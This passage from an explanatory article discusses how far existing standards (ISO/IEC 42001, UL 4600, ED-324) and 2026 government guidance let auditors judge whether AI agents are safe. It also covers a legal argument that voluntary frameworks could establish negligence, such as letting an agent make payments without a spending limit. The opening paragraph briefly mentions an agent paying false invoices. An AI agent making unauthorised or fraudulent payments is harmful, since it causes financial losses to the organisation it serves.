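Few existing standards would let an auditor judge whether a particular agent is safe. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, but a company with an excellent process for reviewing agents can still have an agent that pays false invoices. UL 4600, a standard for driverless cars and similar products, is closer to what an auditor needs because it sets out what a safety case should address, though it does not set a minimum level of performance.

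The cybersecurity agencies of the United States and its close intelligence partners published guidance on AI agents in May 2026. According to Zietsman, they recommend that organisations set up governance before deploying an agent and keep human oversight throughout, but acknowledge that "evaluation methods are not mature". ED-324, aviation's delayed standard for trained software, had a target date of December 2026 but doesn't cover office agents.

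Even voluntary standards may have legal force in the United States. Kierans and colleagues argue that courts could use frameworks such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to decide whether a developer was negligent. They cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat unfit because it had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a company that let an agent make payments without a spending limit could be liable for the losses even if none of its competitors set such limits.
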